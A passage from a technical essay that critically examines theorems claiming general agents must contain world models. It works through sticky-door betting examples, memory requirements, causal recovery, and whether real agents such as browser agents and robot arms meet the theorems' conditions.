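Richens and colleagues can accept all of this. They write that their theorem proves that a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. The table is therefore consistent with their theorem, but it is a counterexample to the further claim that a competent agent must simulate its environment or plan with a model of it.

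### How large the table has to be

The usual reply is that no real agent could be a table of this kind. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that, as the number of entries grows, a program that stores the table eventually becomes longer than one that computes the answers. Efficient coding shortens the table but doesn't stop it growing.

The strength of this reply depends on which goals the table has to cover. Theorem 1 assumes competence at every composite goal up to depth n, which is far too many for a table even in the sticky door example. Two states and two actions give four state-action pairs, which form 15 non-empty sets. With three possible time limits, there are 45 basic goals and 2,070 sequences of one or two of them. A composite goal is any non-empty collection of these sequences, so there are about 10⁶²³ composite goals of depth two or less, counting goals as different if they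 are written differently.

The proof, however, uses only the bets. The environment in the 2025 experiment had 20 states and 5 actions, which gives 2,000 transition probabilities. With 300 tries per bet, a table would have to store about 600,000 first moves, each a choice between two actions, plus 400 entries for finding the way back to a given state. That is about 75 kilobytes, tiny compared with modern networks. The size objection therefore rules out only a table that meets the theorem's stated assumption, which is stronger than the proof requires.

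We can compress the table because an optimal agent's answers for each transition switch only once, from "more than r" to "at most r". The switch point can replace all 301 entries for that transition, and dividing it by 300 gives the observer's estimate of the transition probability. The compressed table is therefore a list of transition probabilities with a rule for comparing each one with r. It takes up a little over 2 kilobytes, and changing a number in it changes the robot's bets accordingly. A robot with this table does have an encoded model of the dynamics and uses it, although it still doesn't simulate anything.

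So a limit on storage can imply that an agent encodes the model we recover from it. But the limit is an extra assumption about the agent, and whether training favours compressed solutions is a separate question. An agent could also be one of many things between a full table and a planner. The essay *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* describes a system that memorises a modest stock of situations and responses and interpolates between them. The essay argues that such a system fails when the best policy can't be interpolated from a small stock. That is plausible, but applying the argument to a given set of tasks requires showing that they meet this condition.

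Some researchers are trying to prove directly that certain behaviour requires a certain structure. *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* shows that finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states, must share a structural feature if they meet certain robustness criteria. This is a small step towards proving the conjecture that anything that behaves like an agent must be built like one, which the paper calls the agent structure problem.

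### From the policy to the activations

In their conclusion, Richens and colleagues go further and write that a world model "must be encoded in the activations" of any sufficiently capable and general agent, because the policy is a function of those activations. They take this as theoretical support for the search for world models inside networks.

The inference is flawed because a policy pairs every state and goal with an action, whereas a network's activations are the values it computes for one particular state and goal. In a single forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output, the activations only need to determine one action.

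When r is 5, the robot bets on "at most 5". That one answer shows only that a push works less than about 55% of the time, and it gives no information about the other transition probabilities. The observer gets the estimate of 0.3 only by combining the answers for different values of r. In the environment with 20 states, the observer might combine 600,000 answers, each carrying at most one bit.

The inference does hold for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Let I stand for mutual information, the average number of bits that one thing provides about another. Processing can't add information about the environment, so

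I(environment; weights) ≥ I(environment; policy)

I(environment; activations on one input) ≥ I(environment; action on that input).

The right-hand side of the first line can be large, but in the second line it is at most log₂ m bits for an agent with m actions. The recovery theorem therefore guarantees that the weights as a whole carry a lot of information about the dynamics, possibly in a form that nobody could read without running the network on every bet. It doesn't guarantee that any single forward pass contains more than a small part of that information.

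This also affects how a researcher would look for the model. In a fixed environment the probability of 0.3 never changes, so no activation can vary with it and a probe has nothing to learn from. The researcher would have to compare different transitions and test whether the activations during a bet on each one reveal its probability. The theorem doesn't imply that this test will succeed.

If the robot instead meets a new door in each episode and has to learn its stickiness from experience, the weights can't contain the stickiness, because it differs from door to door. If the robot also doesn't yet know which bet is coming and can't look back at the raw record of its pushes, its internal state has to carry enough information for all of the bets. This argument is about memory and needs separate theorems.

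### Model-free training and agents without models

Richens and colleagues also conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". In their view, any agent trained to generalise to long tasks must learn a world model, which removes a key reason to use model-free methods and favours architectures with an explicit model.

"Model-free" can describe a training method that never fits a predictor of the next state, or an agent that ends up with no model. The theorem rules out general agents without a recoverable model, but it doesn't restrict how agents are trained. Trial and error was enough to write the robot's table, and Letcher and colleagues recovered accurate dynamics from agents trained only to estimate rewards. Richens and colleagues recommend extracting world models from capable "model-free" agents, which assumes that model-free training can produce them.

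The theorem sets a minimum on the data any training method needs. Suppose a method reliably produced robots with a failure rate of at most 0.1 on goals up to depth 201, whatever the stickiness of the door. Anyone could then run the recovery algorithm on such a robot and estimate the stickiness to within 0.05. Estimating it by counting takes about 84 pushes just to get a typical error of 0.05, so no method could produce such robots from only a handful of pushes. This applies to model-free training too, which must collect the information a predictor would need even if it never builds one.

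This part of the claim is sound. Richens and colleagues infer from it that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world, and possibly much harder. If a domain is too complicated to model, nobody can guarantee that an agent will generalise to long tasks in it. Model-free methods don't avoid this difficulty for agents as general as the theorem requires. Engineers may still prefer these methods for other reasons, such as avoiding the computation needed to run a model before every action.

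The argument also doesn't refute Brooks, whose robots get information from the world when they need it. The betting robot can't do this, because it has to commit to a bet with its first move, before it has touched the door. If it could push the door a few dozen times before betting, it could do well without knowing anything about the door in advance. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent will need to do some learning during the task wherever it can't learn the dynamics beforehand.

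### How much one reward function reveals

Many trained systems have a single objective instead of thousands of goals. For these systems, the relevant result is the earlier one from Harwood and colleagues that learning which policy is optimal provides n log m bits about an environment with n states and m actions.

The figure is the same whether the agent maximises its total reward over a fixed period, its average reward over unlimited time, or a discounted sum in which later rewards count for less. If the period is one step, every state must also be a possible starting state. The initial probabilities over environments needn't be uniform, as long as relabelling the actions would leave them unchanged. A more elaborate reward function doesn't make the optimal policy more informative by this measure.

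In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, an optimal policy provides 20 × log₂ 5 ≈ 46 bits. If all transition functions are equally likely initially, locating every transition probability within an interval 0.01 wide takes roughly 7,000 bits. An observer would need the optimal policies for at least 150 different reward functions to learn that much, and more if the information from those policies overlapped.

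Writing down the policy also takes 46 bits, since it specifies one of five actions for each of 20 states. Everything in the policy is thus information about the environment, but optimal behaviour here requires no "model" beyond that list of 20 actions. A particular agent may know far more than its behaviour reveals, as the planner in front of the door does.

The result covers only optimal agents that see the full state, have no memory and never choose at random. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much an observer could learn from a nearly optimal policy, which is the case that matters for trained networks.

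### Effects of actions and causes within a state

The kind of information recovered also differs between theorems. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Questions of association concern what goes with what, such as how often the bell rings when the door is open. Questions of intervention concern what would happen if someone acted, such as whether the bell would ring if someone opened the door by hand. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened on a particular occasion if someone had acted differently.

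A transition function can be used to predict the effects of interventions, at least where the interventions are the agent's own actions. The condition, given in Nayebi's Corollary 1, is that choosing an action has the same effect as imposing it from outside. If the outcome probabilities in the two cases differ by at most ε, the average error in the recovered effects exceeds the ordinary bound by at most ε. The condition would fail for a robot whose motor engaged only when the latch was already loose, because pushes would then coincide with loose latches and seem more effective than they are.

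The earlier example of the door and the bell shows what a transition function can leave open, and numbers make the problem more precise. Suppose a push at the closed door has four possible outcomes:

| | Bell rings | Bell is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Door opens | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Door stays closed | 0.07 | 0.63 |

One explanation is that opening the door triggers the bell. The door opens with probability 0.3, and the bell rings 90% of the time if it opens and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Another is that the bell's circuit releases the lock. The bell rings with probability 0.34, and the door opens 79% of the time if it rings and about 5% of the time if it doesn't. Both explanations give exactly the figures in the table.

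A robot needs only these figures to plan, but they fit both explanations. If an electrician disconnects the bell, a push still opens the door 30% of the time on the first explanation, but only about 5% on the second. Richens and colleagues make the same point with two variables, X and Y. Even when X causes Y, almost all joint probabilities of X and Y are equally compatible with Y causing X.

### Agents that adapt to changes

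*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that agents able to cope with enough changes of this sort must have learned the direction of causation. The agent makes one decision to maximise one utility function. Its environment consists of variables linked by cause and effect, some of which the agent may be unable to observe. A change, or distribution shift, acts directly on one or more variables, for example by fixing a variable at some value or reversing it. The agent also faces mixtures, in which various changes occur with stated probabilities, and it knows which mixture it faces.

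Suppose a robot in the next room can't see the door and has to predict whether the bell will ring when someone pushes it. The observer tells the robot that the door will be held shut, and that with probability r someone will also ring the bell by hand. If the door works the bell, the chance of hearing it is

r + (1 − r) × 0.1,

which reaches ½ at r = 0.44. If the bell releases the lock, holding the door shut has no effect on the bell, so the chance is

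r + (1 − r) × 0.34,

which reaches ½ at r = 0.24. The robot should switch its prediction from silence to ringing at that point, and the observer can see where it does. As with the sign beside the corridor, a known probability serves as a measuring stick for an unknown one.

Richens and Everitt's proof uses switching points of this kind. For almost all tasks in which the best decision depends on the environment, knowing the optimal decisions under every mixture is enough to work out the complete causal graph, and its probabilities, for all variables that influence the utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects the spread of the utility but not its average.

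If the agent's expected utility is always within δ of the best possible, the observer recovers an approximate causal model. The model's error is proportional to δ when δ is small, and it may omit weak causal links. (This δ is a difference in utility, not a proportion like the failure rate.) Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with a good causal model can work out good decisions under all these changes.

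They illustrate the result with a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a particular treatment. To make good decisions there without first going through trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases affect symptoms. They expect the same of any medical AI that can adapt as well as the doctor.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent has to cope with changes to every relevant variable, including hidden ones. Its decision also can't affect the utility by changing the environment, so the theorem covers the robot that predicts the bell but not one that pushes the door. Richens and Everitt expect that this restriction could be removed, and that agents that handle fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model. In the theorem, the agent is told which change has occurred, but the result would also apply to an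 agent that adapts without being told.

The lookup-table objection applies here too. The robot could store a prediction for each of many mixtures. If the mixtures were finely spaced, we could infer the direction of causation from the list, even though the list doesn't represent it anywhere. Richens and Everitt are right that an adaptive policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. But their slogan that there is no robust control without "understanding" is true only because they define understanding as having learned such a model.

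The theorem supports a firmer conclusion about training. A learner that has only observed doors and bells without interference can learn the four probabilities in the table, but both explanations fit those probabilities. So no training method can guarantee good predictions after someone holds the door shut, unless it adds assumptions or other data. Adapting to changes therefore requires training data that settle the causal questions, however the network uses them.

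Richens and colleagues use this theorem to criticise experiments in which researchers alter a network's supposed world model and check that its behaviour changes to match. They warn in a footnote that treating a match as evidence risks circular reasoning, because a network that responds well to interventions must already have a causal model. But the researchers can observe whether the behaviour matches instead of assuming it will, and a network without such a model could fail the test.

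### Counterfactuals

Neither kind of competence is enough, in general, to answer counterfactual questions. Nayebi's Corollary 2 proves this for the transition function using two environments, which can be pictured as two doors. Each door has a hidden latch that lands up or down with equal probability before every move.

| Latch | First door | Second door |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Opens if pushed or pulled | Opens only if pushed |
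| Down | Stays closed | Opens only if pulled |

A push opens either door half the time, and so does a pull. The doors have identical transition functions, so for any given goal, every policy has the same chance of success at both. If a robot pushes and the door opens, the latch was up. A pull would also have opened the first door, but not the second. An observer could not work out from the robot's behaviour whether a pull would have worked, even if the robot were a perfect agent.

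Answering the question requires knowing how the hidden latch combines with each action, and Nayebi concludes that this takes an explicit causal model of the randomness. The problem doesn't arise in a deterministic environment, because the transition function gives a single outcome for each action in each state and so also determines what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

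## Theorems about what an agent must remember

A robot that meets a new door in each episode has to learn about the door by pushing it, and then remember what happened. Let M be the robot's memory state, which is some function of its history, h. The robot's past can affect its actions only through M:

P(action | h, goal) = P(action | M(h), goal).

If two histories lead to the same memory state, the robot behaves identically after both. So if good performance requires different actions after the two histories, a good robot's memory must differ between them. This conclusion is about the agent's internal state, which the recovery theorem of Richens and colleagues hardly constrains. The robot also uses the difference in memory, in the sense introduced earlier, because replacing one memory state with the other would make the robot act as though it had the other history.

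The argument covers only information that the robot can't get by looking again when it has to act.

### Wentworth's repaired theorem

The good regulator theorem assumes that the regulator sees the system directly, so it has nothing to remember. In the final theorem of *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth instead lets information arrive at two different times. The regulator first receives data X about a system S and stores something, M. Later it receives Y, which determines the task it faces, and it has to act on M and Y alone. The theorem has four conditions:

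- The regulator maximises expected utility.
- It has to keep information from X until Y arrives.
- M contains as little information as possible without making performance worse.
- The tasks are varied enough. If two sets of data lead to different probabilities for the states of S, the best action differs for at least one value of Y.

Under these conditions, M is equivalent to the posterior P(S | X), the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the system's states given the data. Two sets of data lead to the same memory state exactly when they lead to the same posterior.

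Suppose half of all doors are loose and half are stiff. A push opens a loose door with probability 0.8 and a stiff door with probability 0.2. The robot pushes a door three times, closing it whenever it opens.

| Openings in three pushes | Possible orders | Chance that the door is loose | Chance that the next push opens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
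| 3 | 1 | 0.985 | 0.79 |

Later the robot gets one attempt to reach the next room, either by a single push or by the side corridor, where a sign gives the chance that the corridor is clear. Suppose the sign can read 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. For any two rows of the table, at least one of these readings makes a push the better choice in one row and the corridor better in the other. So an optimal robot with minimal memory has exactly four memory states, one for each number of openings, although there are eight possible records of the three pushes. The theorem doesn't determine how the robot encodes these states, which could be four numbers or four colours.

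The proof first shows that if two records lead to different posteriors, their memory states must differ, because some task calls for different actions. It then shows that distinguishing records with the same posterior would waste memory, because in every task the same action is best after either record. Wentworth simplifies the proof by assuming that there is only one optimal policy, but argues that the conclusion holds without this assumption.

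According to Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, people have named this result the "Gooder Regulator" theorem.

### A single task or an unlimited memory

If the sign always reads 0.5, the robot needs to remember only whether the door opened at least twice. That takes one bit, whereas remembering the number of openings would take two. If the sign always reads 0.9, the corridor is always better, so the robot needs no memory and, like the hook in the draughty corridor, is optimal without any information about the door.

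A typical robot navigation system estimates the robot's position and then chooses a movement based on that estimate. In *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023) point out that a simpler system may be enough for some tasks, and they study the smallest internal system that can do a given task.

If its memory didn't have to be minimal, the robot could store the full record of its three pushes (about 2.8 bits) and the colour of the door, and still be optimal. The first half of Wentworth's proof still applies, so the memory must contain enough information to determine the posterior. But the robot never has to calculate the posterior, because a table could pair each record and sign directly with an action. A video of the three pushes also determines the posterior, but few people would call it a model of the door.

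The minimality requirement therefore distinguishes an agent that stores a belief from one that stores a transcript. This distinction matters for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, because they can access everything in their input. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue that, as a result, transformers have no inherent incentive to compress the past.

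### Prediction as a series of bets

Wentworth's theorem requires an agent to make perfect decisions and to store no more information than it needs. Nayebi requires low average regret instead of perfect decisions, and most of Nayebi's results don't require the memory to be minimal.

These results describe an agent's situation by what it would observe, without assigning probabilities to hidden states. A test is a sequence of actions and a possible result, such as "push twice, and see the door open both times". The actions in a test are interventions, not observed choices. Each test has some probability of success given the agent's history so far, and the list of these probabilities is the agent's predictive state. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) explains that anyone who knows the expected outcomes of all possible tests knows everything about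 the system's state. The last column of the table above gives one entry of the robot's predictive state.

Nayebi turns each test into a bet. The agent reports whether it expects the test to succeed, the prescribed actions follow, and the agent wins if its report was right. The report itself has no effect on the environment. If a test has a 0.8 chance of success, an agent that bets the wrong way with probability w wins with probability

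0.8(1 − w) + 0.2w = 0.8 − 0.6w.

The best possible chance is 0.8, so its regret is 0.6w/0.8 = 0.75w. If the test's probability is m above or below ½, the regret is w × 4m/(1 + 2m), the same formula as for Nayebi's bets on transition probabilities.

An agent with low regret therefore rarely bets the wrong way on predictable tests. Suppose the agent's average regret over some mix of histories and tests is δ̄, and γ is the smallest margin that counts as predictable. Then the chance that a randomly chosen test is predictable and the agent bets the wrong way on it is at most δ̄/c, where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). With γ = 0.3, c is 0.75, so an average regret of 0.03 limits this chance to 0.04. If 40% of the tests are predictable by that margin, the agent bets the wrong way on at most 10% of those predictable tests.

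Unlike the failure rate of Richens and colleagues, δ̄ is an average, so the agent can perform very badly after rare histories without raising δ̄ much. But the result doesn't guarantee anything about a particular test, and it depends on the mix of tests. If nearly all the tests succeed, an agent that always bets on success has low regret and needs no memory. Nayebi excludes such cases by requiring that a substantial share of the tests probably succeed and a substantial share probably fail.

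### The cost of merging two histories

The most important result about memory limits how often a competent agent can merge histories that call for opposite bets. Suppose the robot passes a label that reads "loose" or "stiff", each half the time, and then stops at the closed door, where it can no longer see the label. It has to bet on whether one push will open the door. The probability that it will is 0.8 if the label read "loose" and 0.2 if it read "stiff".

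If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, it must bet on "open" with the same probability, q. Its regret is then:

- 0.75(1 − q) after "loose"
- 0.75q after "stiff"

The average is 0.375 whatever q is. Any robot with a lower average regret must have a memory that distinguishes the two labels.

In Nayebi's general theorem, someone draws a pair of histories that end in the same observation and then draws a test. Let A be the chance that the agent's memory merges the two histories and the test calls for opposite bets on them, each with a margin of at least γ. The agent's average regret over the pair is then at least

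A × c/2.

In the example, A is 1 for a robot that ignores the label. If only one test in ten is about the door, A falls to 0.1 and the bound falls to 0.0375, so a robot with an average regret of 0.04 could ignore the label.

Even a robot that does remember the label needs only one bit, such as the position of a switch. It doesn't need to store the numbers 0.8 and 0.2, and the rule "if the switch is up, bet on open" completes its policy. The theorem proves that a competent robot encodes and uses a distinction between the doors, but this robot does so without simulating a push. The theorem also doesn't limit how complicated the encoding is, so a simple probe might not detect the distinction.

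Nayebi derives two further corollaries by choosing the tests differently. If the tests fall into separate groups, such as tests about doors and tests about lights, an agent with low enough regret must remember the distinctions that matter for each group. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, but the agent could store all of these distinctions in the same set of numbers, without separating them by group. If the correct bet depends on which of several regimes the environment is in, the agent must keep track of the regime. Nayebi compares such persistent variables to moods and emotions in animals, in function but not in experience. The comparison is loose, because the robot's one-bit switch meets the corollary's conditions.

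### From the likelier outcome to the probability

These bets are fair, meaning the agent wins the same amount for correctly predicting success or failure, so the best choice depends only on which outcome is more likely. The next push has a 0.68 chance of opening the door after two openings in three pushes, and a 0.79 chance after three openings. The robot should bet on "open" in both cases, so it loses nothing on this test by merging the two cases.

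Other tests can separate the two cases. The chance that the next three pushes all succeed is 0.41 after two openings and 0.504 after three, so the best bet is against three successes in the first case and for them in the second. But a robot that always bets against them has an average regret of less than 1% over the two cases, so a robot that is allowed a small error can still merge them.

In some environments, even the full set of fair bets doesn't determine the probabilities. Nayebi proves this with an example like the following. A light in the next room is either permanently on or permanently off, and the robot hasn't seen it yet. Suppose it is on with probability r above ½. Any test about what the robot will see succeeds in both cases, in neither, only if the light is on, or only if it's off. The best rule is to bet on success whenever the test would succeed with the light on. This rule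 is the same for r = 0.6 and r = 0.9, so we can't tell these values apart even from perfect answers to every fair bet.

Threshold bets solve this problem in the same way as the signs beside the corridor. The agent chooses between betting that the test will succeed and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An observer repeats the offer with K lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced. The share of lotteries that the agent turns down is an estimate of the probability that the test succeeds. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An optimal robot that has seen one opening in three pushes turns down the first three, so the estimate is 0.3. The true probability is 0.32.

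If the agent's average regret over these offers is δ̄, the average squared error of the estimates is at most

2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. With one lottery it can be as large as 0.5, so the estimate may be useless, as one would expect from the light example. An average regret of 1% raises the limit for ten lotteries to 0.15, and adding more lotteries barely reduces it, because small errors in a probability hardly affect an agent's chance of winning. An agent whose estimate is wrong by e chooses badly only for lotteries between its estimate and the true probability, which reduces its average chance of winning by about e²/2. An error of 0.14 reduces that chance by only about one percentage point.

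Since the agent's answers depend on its history only through M, anyone who knew M and the policy could calculate the same estimates. So a memory that allows good performance on threshold bets must determine the probabilities to about this accuracy. This is an approximate version of the first half of Wentworth's proof, which doesn't need minimality either.

Separate estimates for each history don't give a rule for updating them. To get one, Nayebi assumes a finite set of core tests whose probabilities change linearly with each action and observation. Low regret on threshold bets about these tests and slightly longer versions of them is then enough to recover the update rule. This comes close to recovering a transition function under partial observability, but the rule describes changes in predictions rather than in hidden states.

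### Agents that don't know which environment they are in

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a related theorem for agents that pursue long-term rewards. The environment is one of several "domains", which differ in their dynamics. The agent sees the state and knows its goal, but must infer the domain from experience.

The theorem concerns pairs of domains that share a bottleneck, a state that every nearly optimal policy reaches with probability at least ρ. The good actions at the bottleneck must be different in the two domains, and better than all others by at least g. Suppose the agent's total reward is within ε of the best possible for every goal and domain. If D is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards at the time of the bottleneck, the distributions of its memory states there must differ between the two domains by at least

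1 − 2ε/(ρDg).

The measure is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With ρ = 1, D = 0.95, g = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the measure is at least 0.79. Someone who saw the agent's memory at the bottleneck could then tell two equally likely domains apart at least 89% of the time.

Yamin and colleagues tested these ideas in a small grid with a corridor that leads to a fork. The goal is at the end of the upper or lower arm. In one domain the "up" and "down" actions work normally, and in the other they are swapped. They trained several kinds of agent, then fitted a probe to predict the domain from each agent's internal state at the fork.

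| Agent | Success rate | Probe accuracy, first visit | Probe accuracy, later visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Last three positions and last two actions | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent network, positions only | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent network, positions and actions | 0.78 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

On the first visit to the fork, no agent has any evidence about the domain. After trying one arm and returning, an agent with memory can work out the domain from how it moved, and the probe can then read the domain from its internal state. An agent that guessed at the fork and stuck to its guess would succeed 50% of the time. The memoryless agent did even worse, which Yamin and colleagues attribute to conflicting training signals at the fork that often kept it from settling on an arm. A recurrent agent given the domain also succeeded only 78% of the time, so lack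 of information doesn't fully explain the recurrent agents' failures either.

The experiment illustrates the argument, but the agents in it can't satisfy the theorem's premise. The theorem compares an agent with the best policy for each domain, which takes the correct arm immediately and so visits the fork only once. An agent that doesn't know the domain will take the wrong arm in at least one of the two domains, or lose time in some other way. Its memory can't distinguish the domains on the first visit, so by the theorem it can't be close enough to optimal in both. The theorem applies only where an agent can identify the domain before the bottleneck with little loss in performance. Nayebi's results avoid this problem by comparing an agent with the best bet given its own history.

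A second theorem assumes that someone can read from the agent's memory how valuable each action is for a family of extra goals. If these values depend only on what happens in the next step, the memory also determines the probabilities of the next state, up to a limited error. This is correct, but the values are themselves predictions about the next state, so the theorem assumes most of what it proves. It does not derive the presence of these values in memory from the agent's competence. The decoder in the proof also finds some history that leads to the same memory state and looks up the true dynamics for that history, which can be an arbitrarily complicated procedure.

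In the experiment, a small network was trained to predict the next position from an agent's internal state at the fork. For the recurrent agent that saw only positions, the network's error rate was 17%, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common next position. For the memoryless agent, both error rates were 28%.

### Many goals, few distinctions

Competence at many goals doesn't always require a detailed memory. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, study a case with two actions and infinitely many goals. Imagine a robot that can throw a ball in two ways, where each throw's landing point depends on some hidden state of the ball. The goal can be any point g = (g₁, g₂) on the floor, and the cost is the squared distance between that point and where the ball lands. The difference in expected cost between the two throws is

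κ − 2(g₁d₁ + g₂d₂).

Here d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the throws' average landing points in each direction, and κ is the difference between their average squared distances from the origin. The robot can choose the better throw for every goal by remembering these three numbers, however complicated the posterior over the ball's hidden state is. It could remember even less, because doubling all three numbers wouldn't change any of its choices.

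In Wentworth's terms, these tasks aren't varied enough. Two different posteriors can give the same three numbers, and then no goal requires different throws. Nayebi acknowledges that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between things its goals never test. So before concluding that a capable agent remembers some fact about its world, one has to show that its tasks require different actions depending on that fact, and often enough for mistakes to matter.

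The networks in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) also keep a coarse summary of their evidence. In that study, the correct belief about a hidden cause can take five values. After the layer that combines the observations, the networks' internal belief takes only three, which correspond to evidence for, evidence against, and conflicting evidence. The strength of the evidence is lost at that point, as it would be in the memory of an agent that only had to make fair bets.

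### When two agents share a representation

Some researchers hypothesise that general learning pressures drive different networks towards the same statistical model of reality. Nayebi offers a corollary as a complementary explanation. For each history, write down whether each test probably succeeds, probably fails, or is too close to call, using the margin γ. Call this list the history's profile. Nayebi considers two agents that face the same tests and assumes that:

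- Both agents' average regret approaches zero.
- Each agent's memory is minimal, so histories with the same profile lead to the same memory state.
- Whenever two histories have different profiles, some test calls for opposite bets on them, each with a margin of at least γ.

The two agents' memory states then correspond one to one. Because each agent has low regret, it can't merge histories with different profiles, and because it is minimal, it must merge histories with the same profile, so both agents sort histories into the same groups.

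Minimality is essential because without it, two agents can both be perfect at every task involving the door and still have different representations. For example, one robot might store the number of openings while another stores the full record of its pushes. They share some information, since the number can be calculated from the record, but the full record can't be recovered from the number.

The condition on opposite bets is also hard to meet. It fails, for example, when the only test is "push once, and see the door open" and γ = 0.2. After three openings the test probably succeeds, with probability 0.79, but after two openings it's too close to call, with probability 0.68. The profiles differ, but there is no test on which the agent must make opposite bets, so the corollary doesn't apply. With γ = 0.1 the condition holds, but there are only two profiles, so a minimal memory contains just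 one bit.

Even when all the conditions hold, the translation can be any relabelling. It doesn't have to preserve which memory states are close together, so the corollary gives no reason to expect two networks' activations to have similar geometry. The agreement also isn't specific to intelligent agents. Sakcak and colleagues prove that minimal internal systems for a task are unique under some general conditions, and these systems can be as simple as a filter with a few states.

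## Whether real agents meet the theorems' conditions

People who cite a theorem when discussing a deployed system usually mean the recovery theorem of Richens and colleagues. Applying it requires showing that the system's environment satisfies the theorem's assumptions (premise 2) and that the system is competent enough in that environment (premise 3). Two typical systems, a language-model agent that books travel through a web browser and a robot arm that stacks blocks on a table, both violate several of these conditions. Later theorems relax many of the conditions, but always with a tradeoff.

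### Finite, fixed and reversible environments

A browser has finitely many states, but it can have very many. To recover the whole transition function, an observer needs on the order of N × |A| × |S|² bets, where N is the number of tries in each bet. With 100 tries per bet, the totals are as follows.

| Environment | States | Actions | Bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random test environment | 20 | 5 | 200,000 |
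| Maze | 625 | 5 | 195 million |
| Web form with 20 tick boxes | About 1 million | 20 | 2 million billion |

At one bet per second, 200,000 bets take a little over two days and 195 million take six years. The observer can save time, because the proof needs only two neighbouring values of r between which the agent's choice changes. Repeatedly halving the range of r finds such a pair in about seven bets, which reduces these totals to about 14,000 and 14 million. Knowing the environment's structure helps even more. If every move in the maze leads either to one neighbouring cell or nowhere, each move has only one unknown probability. But then the observer has supplied part of the model instead of recovering it from the agent.

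The robot arm's joint angles and the blocks' positions vary continuously, so there are infinitely many states. Engineers can group them ("the red block is on the left"), but the groups don't satisfy the Markov condition if a grasp's success depends on exactly where the block is. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) simplify the actions instead. Their agents choose among large actions, such as "pick up the orange block", and ready-made controllers work out the joint movements. A model recovered from such an agent describes the results of these large actions, but not how the arm moves.

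The transition probabilities also have to stay fixed, but they can change when a website changes its layout or a gripper wears out. Including the date in the state would keep the probabilities for each date fixed, but it would break the condition that every state is reachable from every other, because the agent can't return to an earlier date.

The reachability condition often fails because some actions can't be undone. The travel agent can't take back a payment, and the robot can't restore a broken glass. A test environment with a reset button restores reachability, but the recovered model then describes the test environment, not the real one. Nayebi's theorems about memory avoid the problem because each bet ends after a set number of steps, so the agent never has to return to its starting point. They also allow a slow change, such as wear in the gripper, to be a hidden part of the state.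 However, they yield predictions of what the agent will observe, not the environment's transition function.

### Agents that choose at random

Theorem 1 assumes a deterministic agent, but language models usually sample their outputs, so the same instruction can lead to a different first action each time. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes removes this assumption if the agent's failure rate is below ½.

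The limit of ½ comes from coin-tossing. Suppose a robot tosses a coin to choose between "at most r" and "more than r", then makes its tries properly. If the first bet has a chance F of winning, the robot wins with probability

½F + ½(1 − F) = ½.

No policy's success probability can exceed 1, so the coin-tosser's failure rate is at most ½, even though its choices contain no information about the door.

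Below that limit, the regret bound restricts how often the agent can choose the worse bet. If the better bet wins with probability ½ + ε, the agent must choose it with probability at least

1 − δ/2 − δ/(4ε).

In the earlier example with ten tries, "at most 4" wins with probability 0.85. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must therefore choose it at least 88% of the time. The observer looks for the value of r at which the robot's more frequent choice changes, and may have to ask the same question many times to find it.

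With N tries, Cifuentes proves that the error is at most

√(2p(1 − p)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

For the sticky door and 100 tries, the two guarantees compare as follows.

| Failure rate | Largest error, deterministic agent | Largest error, agent that may randomise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.074 |
| 0.4 | 0.059 | 0.109 |
| 0.49 | 0.064 | 0.165 |
| 0.5 | 0.065 | No guarantee |

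For a fairly competent agent, the price of allowing randomness is small. This is one of the easier conditions to give up.

### Agents that can't see the full state

The travel agent can only partially observe its environment, because its browser shows it one page and not the airline's database. Cifuentes proves that the same error bound holds under partial observability, even if every state looks the same to the agent.

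A blindfolded robot at the sticky door shows how this is possible. It signals its bet with its first move, then pushes and pulls at random. Whenever it pushes while the door is closed, the door opens with probability 0.3. It will eventually make all its tries, and its chance of winning is the same as if it could see. The robot needs to know p to choose its first move, but it needs no knowledge for the rest.

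The result depends on two features of the goals. First, they concern the door's true state, so the robot can win a bet without ever finding out. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concerned observations instead, and every state produced the same observation, an agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the door. Second, the goals have no deadline. An agent moving at random through a maze with 625 cells and five actions would try a given action in a given cell roughly once every 3,000 steps, assuming it visited all cells equally often. With a penalty for slowness, random movement would no longer be optimal, and Cifuentes warns that the theorem might then be false.

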